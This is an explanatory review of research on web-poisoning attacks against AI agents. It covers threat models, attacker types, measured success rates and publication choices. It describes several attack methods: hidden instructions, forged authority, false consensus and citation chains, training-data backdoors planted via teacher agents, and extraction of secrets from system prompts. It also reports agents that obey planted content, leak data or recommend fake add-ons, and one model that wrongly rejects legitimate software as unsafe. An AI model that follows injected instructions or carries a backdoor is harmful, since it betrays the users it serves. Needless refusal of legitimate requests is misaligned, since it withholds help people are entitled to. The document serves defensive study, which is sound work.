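# Threat models and release decisions in research on web-poisoning attacks against AI agents

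## What web poisoning is and why publishing research on it is hard

Web poisoning means placing or altering web content so that it misleads or hijacks an AI agent that reads it. The poisoner may be a seller who wants an agent to recommend a product, or a thief who wants it to forward someone's email. Security researchers study such attacks by writing poisoned pages, showing them to agents and counting how often the agents go wrong. The researchers then have working attack material and must decide how much of it to publish. This decision is harder than it is for an ordinary software flaw, largely because of how agents read.

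### How an agent reads the web

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that uses outside tools to carry out a user's task. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. That text is the model's context, and all the agent's information about the task has to pass through it.

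When a user asks a shopping agent for a good electric kettle, the software around the model puts the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into the context. The model writes a search query, and a search service returns a ranked list. In the loop that *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes, each result includes an address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and, when available, the text of the page. All of this also goes into the context. The model then either searches again or writes its answer.

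Some agents that operate a browser work from screenshots, and others work from the page's underlying structure. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents, points out that any string in that structure can reach the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says any webpage, embedded document, advertisement or loaded script could carry malicious instructions.

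A person and an agent can read different documents at the same address. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub that looks ordinary to the project's maintainers. Its raw text contains a comment that GitHub never displays, with instructions for the project's AI agent to copy an access token somewhere it could leak.

What an agent reads can also change what it searches for next. A deep research agent splits a question into sub-questions, searches on each and writes a long report. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, planted documents among the search results of one such agent and scored its reports by the weighted share of claims that matched the planted story. Most of the damage came from the sub-questions that the planted documents led the agent to ask. When the researchers kept the sub-questions from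 a run with one planted document, raising the number of planted documents to five left the score at 14.1 per cent. When they used the sub-questions from a heavily poisoned run instead, the score rose to 22.8 per cent, even with only one planted document in the searches that followed.

David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions. It only predicts the next token, a small unit of text. He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack completely by telling the database which part of a query is data, because the database will never run that part as a command. Language models receive data and instructions through a single channel, much as telephone networks once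 carried voices and control signals together. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a redesign in the 1980s separated the two, so that callers could no longer send control signals by whistling into the handset.

Developers train models to resist planted commands, and recent models resist them far better than older ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists this resistance as the largest gain in its tests of agent safety. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running the model failed in all 129 test scenarios. It also reports that 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models, and only the smallest and fastest model complied, in eight cases.

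These are trained behaviors, though, so they work only with some probability, while the database fix is guaranteed to work. A guarantee has to come from outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum cites CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into code and tracks the origin of every piece of data, so that text from a webpage cannot become a command. Even with CaMeL, the kettle agent still has to weigh a page of reviews, some of which may be false.

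### Planted instructions and planted evidence

Indirect prompt injection is web poisoning in which the content contains instructions that the agent obeys as if its user had given them. Suppose a kettle maker posts a review that ends with a line addressed to AI assistants, telling them to recommend this kettle whatever the other reviews say. An agent that complies has taken an order from a stranger. (In *direct* prompt injection, the person typing to the system writes the malicious instruction.)

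Evidence poisoning is web poisoning that misleads the agent with false evidence instead of giving it instructions. Here the kettle maker posts a review from an invented customer, who complains that the handle of a rival kettle came loose within a week. The agent weighs the reviews, as its user asked, and recommends the wrong kettle. The poisoned pages in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) also manipulate facts and contain no instructions that would hijack the task.

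The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues recognized that once an application retrieves documents, anyone who can write one of those documents can prompt the model remotely, and they compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They sorted the possible harms into categories from computer security, such as data theft, fraud and malware, and built example attacks. In one, hidden text on a page open in Microsoft's Edge browser took control of the Bing Chat assistant in the sidebar. They also warned that people might flood the internet with disinformation to dominate chatbots' summaries, which roughly describes evidence poisoning.

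Their evidence was demonstrations on systems that are now several generations old, and they gave no success rates. The mechanism has outlasted those systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported planted instructions on about 11,700 public pages.

Many defences look for commands, so it matters whether a study tests commands or statements of fact. Chen and colleagues hid two versions of a message in the same invisible parts of a page, one phrased as an order to the agent and the other as a third-person statement of fact. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the order worked in one of 44 queries (2.3 per cent) and the statement in eight (18.2 per cent). On most of the other twelve models, neither version had much effect. When they planted three search results that backed the same product and seemed to come from independent sources, Gemini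 3 Flash endorsed the product in 72.7 per cent of cases. No attack in the main test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested two deployed detectors against injected commands and against ordinary-looking reviews that alleged a safety hazard at competing businesses. The reviews steered the agent in 60.4 per cent of queries, and the commands did so in 66.0 per cent. The detectors flagged between 46 and 84 per cent of the commands, but at most 22 per cent of the reviews. A quarter of the reviews on each test page were the attacker's, which favours the attacker, so the comparison between reviews and commands is more informative than either rate alone.

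In practice the two forms overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes injections that use techniques from social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One was an email written to look like a routine follow-up to a meeting, with the instructions presented as action items. OpenAI argues that recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie.

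Both forms act while the agent is reading. Training-data poisoning is a different attack, in which someone corrupts the text a model learns from and the resulting flaw is present wherever the model is used. Reading-time poisoning, the main subject here, works on a finished model without changing it. It takes effect as soon as an agent reads the page and normally stops when the page no longer reaches the agent, unless the agent has saved the content to its memory. It is also easier to carry out because, as Greshake and colleagues noted, the attacker needs little technical skill and almost no control over the model.

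### What a study has to state

Before testing an attack, researchers have to define a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers, the system under attack, and what the study leaves out. In the kettle example, they might assume that the attacker wants the agent to recommend one brand, can post reviews like any customer, and knows roughly what shoppers ask for, but cannot edit the shop's own pages or see the agent's instructions. They might also assume that the agent can only recommend a kettle, not buy one.

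Placement means getting poisoned content in front of an agent, for example among its search results. Researchers usually calculate the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their goal, only after placement has succeeded. A rate of 60 per cent therefore applies only to agents that have already read the poisoned page, which may be a small fraction of all agents.

Residual risk is the harm still possible after people have applied the defences and followed the publication limits. David C applies the term to prompt injection in general. He thinks no product can fully remove prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Fortune (2025) quoted a similar admission from OpenAI, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

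A study's publication limits form its release boundary, which separates what researchers publish from what they share on request and what they withhold.

### The publishing problem

A developer can load a poisoned page into a test copy of an agent to see whether the attack works, and an attacker can post the same page on a review site. A patch for an ordinary software flaw eventually makes a published attack mostly useless, but no single patch exists for web poisoning. When Chen and colleagues ran the same set of attacks against thirteen models, overall success ranged from 0.0 to 31.4 per cent, so a page that is harmless to one company's agent may still work on another's.

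However, if researchers publish only a headline number without the underlying material, outsiders cannot check it, and numbers in this field are easy to get wrong. Nakibly and Babo used language models to sort hidden text on GitHub. The models labelled 1,019 items as attacks. Human review left 43 attacks, including 11 that the models had labelled as something else, so the automatic count was more than twenty times too high. Zendel and colleagues had a person re-mark 100 answers that a language model had judged. The person and the model agreed in 90 per cent of cases on whether the attack had worked, but agreed much less on how the agent had reached its choice.

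Researchers rarely face an all-or-nothing choice, because they can release the parts of a typical study separately:

- the finding, meaning the bare statement that a certain type of attack works on a certain type of agent
- the success rates, with the models and conditions behind them
- the method, which can be anything from a paragraph of description to a full procedure
- the payloads, meaning the exact text or markup that carries each attack
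- the generator, meaning the program or prompts that produce new payloads
- the logs of what the agent searched for, read and answered
- the names of the affected sites and products
- the defence, ideally with code that others can run

Publishing some of these parts reveals others. Raw logs contain the payloads because they record what the agent read. Chen and colleagues therefore published cleaned-up model outputs and share the raw records only with people who agree not to deploy the material. A detailed method may let a capable reader rebuild the generator, especially now that a language model can do much of the writing. Naming a product warns its users but also helps attackers choose a target.

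Greshake and colleagues had to make most of these decisions without precedents. They informed OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer these models. They published all their prompts, but ran their tests on local files and on applications they had built, and planted nothing on public pages that other people's assistants might retrieve.

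Researchers now hold three competing views on what to release. The first is that they should release everything, including working attacks, so that others can check the results and test their own systems. Nakibly and Babo, for example, published their detection tool and every finding. The second, coordinated disclosure, is that researchers should tell those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public, with an agreed delay called an embargo. Zendel and colleagues set theirs at ninety days. The third, restricted release, is that researchers should publish findings and defences but withhold attack materials or share them only on request. Pan and colleagues followed this approach and withheld their poisoned documents and the scripts that build them.

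## How a threat model defines what the attacker can do

The harm a published attack could do depends partly on who could use it. Anyone with an account can post a review, but very few people can change what a search engine returns. Researchers choose which of these attackers to assume when they write the threat model, and that choice can move an attack's success rate from almost zero to well over half.

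Chen and colleagues specify each part of their threat model for SearchGEO, the framework they use to compare thirteen models, and add a test for whether an attack has worked.

### The system under attack

In SearchGEO, an honest user asks a question, and an agent searches the open web and writes an answer. The 44 questions, eleven each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, all leave room for the agent to recommend a product or service. To give every model the same starting material, Chen and colleagues saved real Google results and served them through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the search engine. In an attacked run, the proxy replaces some of the real results with poisoned ones.

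Zendel and colleagues describe the victim more generally, as any application that reads content from platforms where anyone can post, treats that content as evidence, and turns the model's choice into a recommendation or an action. The shopping agent that reads kettle reviews meets all three conditions. They also assume that the application screens incoming text with an injection detector, so their attacker has to get past a defence that SearchGEO's main test doesn't include.

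People who design defences often make much more pessimistic assumptions about the model. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on protecting browser agents, assumes that an attacker can persuade the model to follow any instruction it reads. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes that the attacker fully controls the model's output as soon as any of the attacker's text reaches it. Real models are harder to fool than these assumptions imply. They make sense for designing a defence, because a defence that holds against total control will also hold against partial control. They would be useless in a study that measures risk, because every attack would succeed by definition.

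### The attacker's goal

The SearchGEO attacker picks a claim in advance, usually that a certain brand is the right choice, and wants the agent to endorse it in its answer. Chen and colleagues used invented brands so a model could not reject one based on information about the product in its training data.

Attackers can have many other goals. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists seven: stealing data, making the agent break its rules, gaining access the attacker lacks, running up costs, committing fraud, planting a lasting backdoor, and tampering with the components developers use to build agents. Some of these are mainly steps towards others. For instance, an attacker might gain access to a company's files to steal them.

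An agent may resist an attacker with one goal but not an attacker with another. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the attacker's brand in only two of 264 attacked runs. In a smaller test, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a fake skill, an add-on that gives an agent program new abilities. Chen and colleagues planted three search results that agreed with each other, a method that had worked on this model once in 44 tries in the main test. This time the model recommended the fake skill in all ten scenarios and supplied the command to install it. Ten scenarios are too few to show how common the problem is, but in a follow-up covering three families of add-ons, the same model accepted 17 of 18 fakes.

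### The attacker's knowledge

The SearchGEO attacker cannot see the agent's standing instructions, reasoning, memory or tool settings. The attacker also cannot know exactly what the agent will search for, because the agent writes its own queries. Chen and colleagues handle this with a query cluster, made up of the main query for a task and the related follow-ups the agent is likely to try. For example, a kettle maker might target "best electric kettle" along with searches about safety, noise and rival brands. Ordinary search marketers also target topics because they can't predict each search.

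Zendel and colleagues assume an attacker with even less knowledge and access. This attacker knows the category of service in which a business competes and needs no access to the model, its prompt, its retrieval system or its detectors.

An attacker can know a lot about an agent while controlling little of the page it reads. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of attacks through images, the attacker is a merchant or advertiser who can change only one region of a page on an honest website, but who has full access to the model that runs the agent. The attacker can use the model to refine an image until the agent takes the wrong action. This access is plausible for agents built on open models, which anyone can download, and the study covers only such agents. The attack would be much harder against a model that its developer keeps private.

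A defence may also have to account for an attacker who knows what the user has asked the agent to do. *Prismata* (2026), a system for confining injected instructions, assumes that attackers may work out the agent's task, for example by tracking the user across websites, and tailor their text to it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of attacks, defences and failures in agents that do research on the web. They argue that success rates are of little use for comparing studies unless researchers report both what the attacker knows and what the attacker can do. In their view, realistic attackers usually know neither the user's exact queries nor the model and prompts behind the agent.

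### The attacker's powers

The SearchGEO attacker controls a set of pages on the open web. Chen and colleagues assume placement: whenever the agent makes a search within the cluster, the results include at least one of the attacker's pages. Searches outside the cluster return only clean results. The attacker cannot change the search engine's ranking algorithm or its collection of pages, and does not control trusted sites such as Wikipedia or those with .gov and .edu addresses. (The attacker can still invent an institute and give it a website.)

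In practice the experiments give the attacker more help than "at least one" suggests. The proxy guarantees that the agent's first search returns poisoned results, either in first place or in the top three places out of ten. The researchers varied the number and position of these results on Gemini 3 Flash. Position made no significant difference. When the results came from apparently independent sources, success rose from 39 per cent with one source to 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Repeating the same source had almost no effect. Whether SearchGEO's attacker is realistic therefore depends more on how easily someone could get three different pages into the results than on whether they could reach the top.

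Researchers can also test whether an agent finds the attacker's text instead of assuming it does. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied agents that look for security flaws with the help of public write-ups. The attacker publishes a false write-up and waits for an agent to find it. In some tests the agent received the write-up directly, and in others it had to retrieve the write-up from a library of 8,651 documents. When the full attack succeeded, the false write-up had ranked at or near the top. When the attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up but rejected it because of stronger evidence, such as code that contradicted it.

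This suggests that getting the agent to read a page is sometimes the easy part. But Park and colleagues used a private copy of the library and removed correct write-ups when they needed the false one to have no competition. An attacker on the open web can't delete other people's write-ups. The setup is most realistic just after someone discloses a new flaw, when few people have written about it.

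### SearchGEO's five attack modes

Chen and colleagues group their attacks into five modes by which part of the search results the attacker manipulates. One mode has two versions, so each model faced six kinds of attack on each of the 44 questions. Each model also had one clean run per question, for a total of 264 attacked cases and 44 clean ones, or 308 in all. After the researchers corrected one judging error, none of the clean runs ended in an endorsement, so the attacks account for the endorsements below.

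| Attack mode | What the attacker does | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, phrased as an order | Puts instructions in parts of one page that software reads and people do not see | 0.3% |
| Hidden text, phrased as a fact | Puts a false statement in the same hidden parts | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | Makes the claim in the short summary that appears among the search results, but not on the page itself | 1.2% |
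| Forged authority | Dresses up one result as the work of an institution or expert | 14.2% |
| False consensus | Plants three results of different kinds, such as a review, a news story and a forum post, that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Forged authority with a citation chain | Plants a fake authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

The attacks that relied on hiding something mostly failed, while those that openly presented plausible evidence often worked. Chen and colleagues think this is because developers train models to recognise and refuse explicit instructions. False evidence contains no such instructions, and the model reaches the attacker's intended conclusion on its own.

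The range from 0.3 to 37.2 per cent covers attackers with different numbers of pages, though. The false consensus and the citation chain each take up three search results, while the other four attacks take up only one. Comparing only the single-result attacks is fairer, and it narrows the range to 0.3 to 14.2 per cent. Forged authority still works far better than hidden orders, but the difference between 14.2 and 37.2 per cent is partly due to the attacker having more pages.

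The averages also give each model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, and the three Gemini models had the highest overall rates. Other models had different weaknesses. On Kimi K2.6, the false consensus worked in 2.3 per cent of cases and the citation chain in 29.5 per cent. Agreement among sources seems not to have been enough to mislead most models outside the Gemini family without an apparent authority behind it. Results also varied by subject. Across all models, the citation chain succeeded in 65.7 per cent of the consumer technology cases and 18.2 per cent of the finance cases.

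Attackers with the same powers can put in different amounts of effort. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* describes three levels of attack that all promote the same false claim. At the lowest level, the claim appears in a bare promotional post. At the middle level, it appears in a plausible guide, review or news item that is partly true. At the highest level, ratings, certifications and user feedback across several pages seem to confirm it. The paper warns that more elaborate support doesn't always fool a given model more often. Some models react strongly to a particular cue, such as a mention of an authority, at any level where it appears.

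An attacker can also get better results without extra powers by choosing a better attack. Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding, in which the attacker's pages promote a made-up criterion for comparing products. If the agent adopts the criterion, its comparison favours the attacker's product. In 3,520 simulated research runs, this made the attacker's product the top pick in 16 to 28 per cent of reports. Planted instructions and ordinary search marketing barely worked on the same budget. So even if the attacks tested in one study rarely succeed, an attacker with the same powers may still find one that works better.

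### The test of success

SearchGEO's main measure is a language model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent's final answer recommends the attacker's brand. Chen and colleagues also scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it moved towards the attacker's aim, and compared this with the score for the clean run on the same question.

The second score detects influence that the main yes-or-no test misses. Among citation-chain attacks that failed that test, 15.0 per cent still moved the answer by at least 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's brand, but eight of its 264 answers shifted by that much. A user who reads such an answer gets slightly worse advice and has no reason to suspect an attack.

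In the test with fake skills, Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the ten fakes, but it also failed to give a useful answer in any of the ten clean runs. In eight of those clean runs, it wrongly rejected the real agent program, or the real way of adding skills to it, as fake or unsafe. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score if the attack success rate were the only measure.

### An attacker limited to reviews and listings

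In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited their attacker to what a reviewer or seller can edit in a real online shop. Their test, StakeBench, runs in a simulated shop where an agent can search, read reviews, and place and manage orders. The attacker can write product reviews, choose their ratings, and edit the product details that a seller provides. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent's standing instructions, the browser or the shop's own systems, and cannot add pop-ups or buttons.

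StakeBench covers twelve kinds of harm to users, sellers and the shop itself, such as leaking someone's personal information, making an unwanted purchase or cancelling an order. Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates and adapted each to twelve product categories, making 264 cases. They tested four agents by pairing two browser-agent programs (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) with two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They ran every case three times on each agent, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs.

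The thirteen templates that use indirect prompt injection succeeded in 41.67 per cent of runs on the most resistant agent, NanoBrowser with GPT-5, and in 68.59 per cent on the least resistant, NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On BrowserUse, they succeeded in about 53 per cent of runs with GPT-5 and 54 per cent with Gemini. The judging model's verdict on attack success matched a person's in 90.66 per cent of the runs that people checked, so judging errors are unlikely to explain rates this high.

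The remaining nine templates give the attacker the much stronger power to write directly into the user's input field. With these templates, the same four agents failed in 76.85 to 92.28 per cent of runs. Wang and colleagues included this result as a reference point for their central argument about threat models. They say that a test which lets the attacker rewrite the agent's instructions, or change any part of a webpage, measures a threat that no reviewer or seller could pose, and so exaggerates the danger to agents in real use.

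All four agents did worse against the stronger attacker, which supports this argument, but the size of the gap is less certain because the direct and indirect templates are different attacks. The argument applies only to reviewers and sellers. A website's owner can change any part of it, so a test that allows this is realistic for that attacker. Even under StakeBench's strict limits, the most resistant agent failed in slightly more than 40% of runs.

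Comparing these figures with SearchGEO's 0.3 per cent for hidden instructions doesn't show that reviewers are more dangerous than people who run websites, because the tests differed. StakeBench used models from 2025, and newer ones resist planted instructions far better. It also placed the instructions in reviews and product details that the agent had reason to read, and its agents could take actions as well as answer questions.

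An attack's success rate also depends on where the injected instruction sits relative to the agent's starting point. Wang and colleagues gave BrowserUse a shopping task and changed only where it started. The attack succeeded in 70.8 per cent of runs that began on the shop's home page and 97.2 per cent of runs that began right at the injected instruction. From the records of these runs, the researchers concluded that some agents had failed at the ordinary shopping steps and never reached the attack. Better navigation could therefore make an agent easier to attack, unless its resistance also improved.

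StakeBench also records whether the agent finished the user's own task. Attacks aimed at users succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the task in fewer than one in five. A shopper would often receive the order as expected and never learn that the agent had also done something for the attacker.

### Attackers in order of power

Luo and colleagues sorted the 34 studies by the kind of attacker they assume. Twenty-three involve someone who publishes their own pages, only three involve someone who edits pages on other people's sites, and two involve someone who controls positions in search results. Combined with the categories in other papers, these attacker types give a rough order of power: commenter, seller, site owner, search manipulator and poisoner of training data.

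**The commenter**, the attacker that Zendel and colleagues assume, can add text to pages that belong to someone else. A commenter can choose a page that agents already read, which is an advantage in what otherwise seems the weakest position. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measures this with recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page. If an agent retrieves the same forum thread for 12 out of 20 questions about kettles, the thread has a recurrence of 0.6, and one comment there could reach the agent on all 12 questions. The agent may still ignore the comment, which recurrence doesn't measure.

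Luo and colleagues found that adding or changing about 13 words on one popular page was enough for agents to retrieve the altered page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs and cite it in 38 to 51 per cent of reports. Although these figures come from a simulation with three open-source research agents, they show why a strict ranking of attackers is misleading. A commenter on a popular thread already has the placement that the owner of a new website must compete for.

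An attack's success can also depend on small details that a commenter controls, such as the rating attached to a review. When Wang and colleagues paired a hostile review with a rating that contradicted it, the success rate fell from 55.56 to 19.44 per cent against GPT-5 but stayed at 86.11 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 apparently checked the review's text against its rating. This gives little protection, because the reviewer also sets the rating and can make it match.

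**The seller** controls a whole listing, including its title, description and pictures. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of pictures in a small study with three packs of the same soft drink. They added false promotional claims to the image of the least popular pack and changed nothing else. This raised the share of runs in which agents chose that pack from 10 per cent to 76.67 per cent. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, they chose it in 23.33 per cent of runs. Advertisers similarly control a region of someone else's page. *Prismata* covers sellers, advertisers and ordinary commenters.

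**The site owner** controls everything on a site, including parts that visitors never see. Almost anyone can set up a new website, which is all that SearchGEO's attacker needs. Owning a site that users already trust gives an attacker much more power, and defences for browser agents often assume that this owner is honest. In one version of the defence in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, for example, site owners mark the parts of a page that outsiders can write, so a dishonest owner could leave a malicious passage unmarked. Owners can also show agents a different page from the one people see, so that someone who checks an agent's source finds nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues found no study among their 34 that looked specifically at this.

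**The search manipulator** decides what appears in the results, for example by buying advertising slots, breaking into a search proxy or supplying a malicious search tool. Luo and colleagues describe two studies of this kind of attacker. In SafeSearch, researchers inserted a single unreliable website into real search results, and the highest success rate was 90.5 per cent. Breadcrumbing found that agents which search repeatedly often dilute a single bad page with good ones, but that an attacker who could add one coordinated entry to the results of every search did much better. Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe this attacker by the number of entries added per search, not the total.

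By this standard, SearchGEO's attacker can do more than the site owner its threat model describes, because guaranteed placement gives the attacker some of the reach of a search manipulator.

**The poisoner of training data** changes the model itself. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied what happens when developers fine-tune a model, meaning that they train an existing model further, on recordings of agents at work. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor. The finished agent should behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a harmless-looking phrase on a webpage, and then send the user's private information to the attacker. The researchers tested three ways to do this:

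- The attacker supplies poisoned recordings. In a simulated customer-service task, 100 poisoned recordings alongside about 4,000 clean ones produced an agent that leaked information in 97.13 per cent of tasks. With only 40, the backdoor did not take hold.
- The attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and a developer downloads it. Further training on clean data left the attack success rate above 90 per cent.
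- The attacker poisons webpages that a "teacher" agent visits while it makes recordings. When the teacher obeys a planted instruction, the recording shows the wrong behaviour, and other agents learn from it.

The attack through the teacher agent links training-data poisoning to ordinary web poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the developer's data, only control of some pages that the teacher will visit. In a web-browsing test with 2.3 per cent of the recordings poisoned, the smaller agent obeyed the injected text in 41 per cent of tasks before fine-tuning and 91.65 per cent afterwards. Before fine-tuning, it completed fewer than 1 per cent of its ordinary tasks, so some of the rise may have come from getting better at carrying out actions of any kind. The models were also small ones from 2024. Even so, Boisvert and colleagues show that a site owner can sometimes poison the training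 data too, and that the damage then persists after the agent leaves the poisoned page.

### One agent and several attackers

Suppose a company wants to build a shopping assistant on Gemini 3 Flash and uses the SearchGEO results to decide whether it is safe. SearchGEO tested the model on the same 44 questions with each attack. If the company assumes an attacker who hides an instruction on one page, the agent looks safe, because that attack worked on one question (2.3 per cent). If it assumes an attacker who uses the page to impersonate an institution, the attack worked on 12 questions (27.3 per cent). If it assumes one who can get three apparently independent pages into the search results, the attack worked on 32 (72.7 per cent).

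All three figures assume placement. To estimate the risk across all relevant searches, the company would have to multiply by the share of searches in which the attacker achieves it:

overall success rate = placement rate × success rate after placement

If the three pages from the strongest of these attackers appear together in only one relevant search in fifty, the overall rate is 0.02 × 72.7 per cent, or about 1.5 per cent, which is lower than the figure for the hidden order. If the attacker could instead plant the same claims on popular pages that appear together in six searches out of ten, the overall rate would be about 44 per cent. Both placement rates are invented for this example. SearchGEO cannot be used to estimate real ones, because its proxy shows the agent the poisoned pages every time.

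## What a threat model leaves out and what risk remains

The company choosing a shopping assistant could get a placement rate from SearchGEO but would have to look elsewhere for other information. SearchGEO also leaves out some attackers and conditions, as every study must. Papers usually describe such omissions as "out of scope", a phrase that covers two different decisions.

### Two meanings of "out of scope"

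An excluded capability is one that researchers assume the attacker lacks, which limits what their results show. For example, if the attacker in a study cannot edit trusted websites, the success rates do not measure how often an attacker who can edit them would succeed.

An excluded use is a use of the published work that its authors rule out and try not to support, such as attacking live sites. Excluding a use doesn't affect whether the results are right.

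SearchGEO puts search rankings out of scope in two ways. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the search engine's ranking algorithm, which is an excluded capability. They also publish no instructions for pushing pages up live rankings, and anyone who wants the full attack documents must agree not to use them for this, which is an excluded use. The experiments assume that the attacker's pages already rank, but a reader who confused the two exclusions might conclude that attackers can't get them ranked.

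*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of exclusions. It tests agents on 128 tasks with malicious instructions planted in material such as webpages, emails and setup guides. The attacker cannot control the model's parameters, its standing instructions, the user's request or the underlying infrastructure, and the paper also excludes training-data poisoning. All tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without real accounts or payments, so the absence of harm to real accounts does not show that the agents would have prevented it.

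### Why exclusions don't stop attackers

Chen and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot see an agent's standing instructions, but a real attacker may be able to extract them by chatting with the product. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the standing instructions of 363 models from a public catalogue and ordered each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a person, then talked 296 of them into revealing it. This result makes secrecy a poor assumption for any assistant open to the public, although the test used a short code rather than a company's full instructions.

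Trusted sites are not out of reach either, because commenters can post on many of them.

Prohibiting certain uses does not stop attackers either, because an agreement not to deploy attack documents binds only the people who sign it. Chen and colleagues wrote their documents with GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, and then edited them by hand. Withholding the documents forces an attacker to repeat this work, which may deter a casual one.

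Excluding attackers from a threat model doesn't remove the risk they pose. Tests can measure some of the remaining risk, namely the attacks that still succeed after researchers add a defence, but they don't measure the risk from excluded attackers.

### What remained after SearchGEO's defences

Chen and colleagues tested a defensive prompt, which adds standing instructions based on advice from the security organisation OWASP. It tells the agent to rank sources by quality, check that sites are authentic, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat everything it retrieves as possibly hostile. They also tested the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to see whether the software around a model changes the results. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on three of the more vulnerable models.

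| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the defensive prompt reduced the number of successful attacks by a net 18 out of 264. Ten of the 18 came from hidden text and misleading snippets, which stopped working entirely, and eight came from false consensus, whose success rate fell from 72.7 to 54.5 per cent. The success rate of forged authority on its own barely changed, and that of the citation chain rose from 65.9 to 68.2 per cent, or one extra success in 44. This may be because the prompt calls for two or three independent sources, and an attacker with three pages can appear to provide them.

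OpenClaw's setup helped two models resist attacks but made the third, Gemini 3 Flash, more vulnerable. Forged authority succeeded against it in 59.1 per cent of cases, up from 27.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They had to tell the agents to search, because with OpenClaw's usual instructions Gemini 3 Flash searched in only 29 per cent of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3 per cent. An agent that doesn't search is safe from poisoned search results, but its answers may be out of date.

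All these rates are for an attacker who doesn't adapt. The attack pages were written without the defensive prompt in mind, and someone who knew about the prompt could rewrite them to get around it.

An agent can notice an attack and still carry it out. When Bai and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.2 on the agent program OpenClaw, it identified a specific security risk in 92.2 per cent of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7 per cent. Both therefore happened in at least 46.9 per cent of runs. With the same model on another program, Nanobot, the attack succeeded in only 12.6 per cent of runs, so a rate measured with one program may not hold for another.

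A success rate also excludes what Chen and colleagues call silent shifts, which are failed attacks that still move an answer noticeably towards the attacker's aim. They made up 15.0 per cent of the citation chain's failures. Successes and silent shifts together meant that the citation chain influenced 46.7 per cent of answers across the thirteen models.

Some of those shifts may be ordinary variation between runs. Hidden text rarely worked, yet about 2.5 per cent of its failures were silent shifts. If that is roughly the background level, most of the silent shifts in the citation chain runs were caused by the attack.

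### From a success rate to a number of users

Suppose that people send a million queries to an assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash, and that one query in a thousand meets poisoned results. Both numbers are invented. The attacks then reach 1,000 queries, and SearchGEO's average rates give the number that succeed:

without the defensive prompt: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.314 = 314

with the defensive prompt: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.246 = 246

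The prompt prevents 68 of the 314 bad recommendations and leaves 246. These figures don't include silent shifts, which would add about 49 answers to the 314 on this model.

The calculation also assumes that attackers use SearchGEO's six kinds of attack equally often. Attackers who knew which kind worked best would use only that. Without the prompt, they would choose false consensus, and 727 of the 1,000 attacks would succeed. With the prompt, they would switch to the citation chain, and 682 would succeed. The prompt therefore reduces the harm by 22 per cent when attackers use all six kinds equally, but by only 6 per cent when they always use the most effective one.

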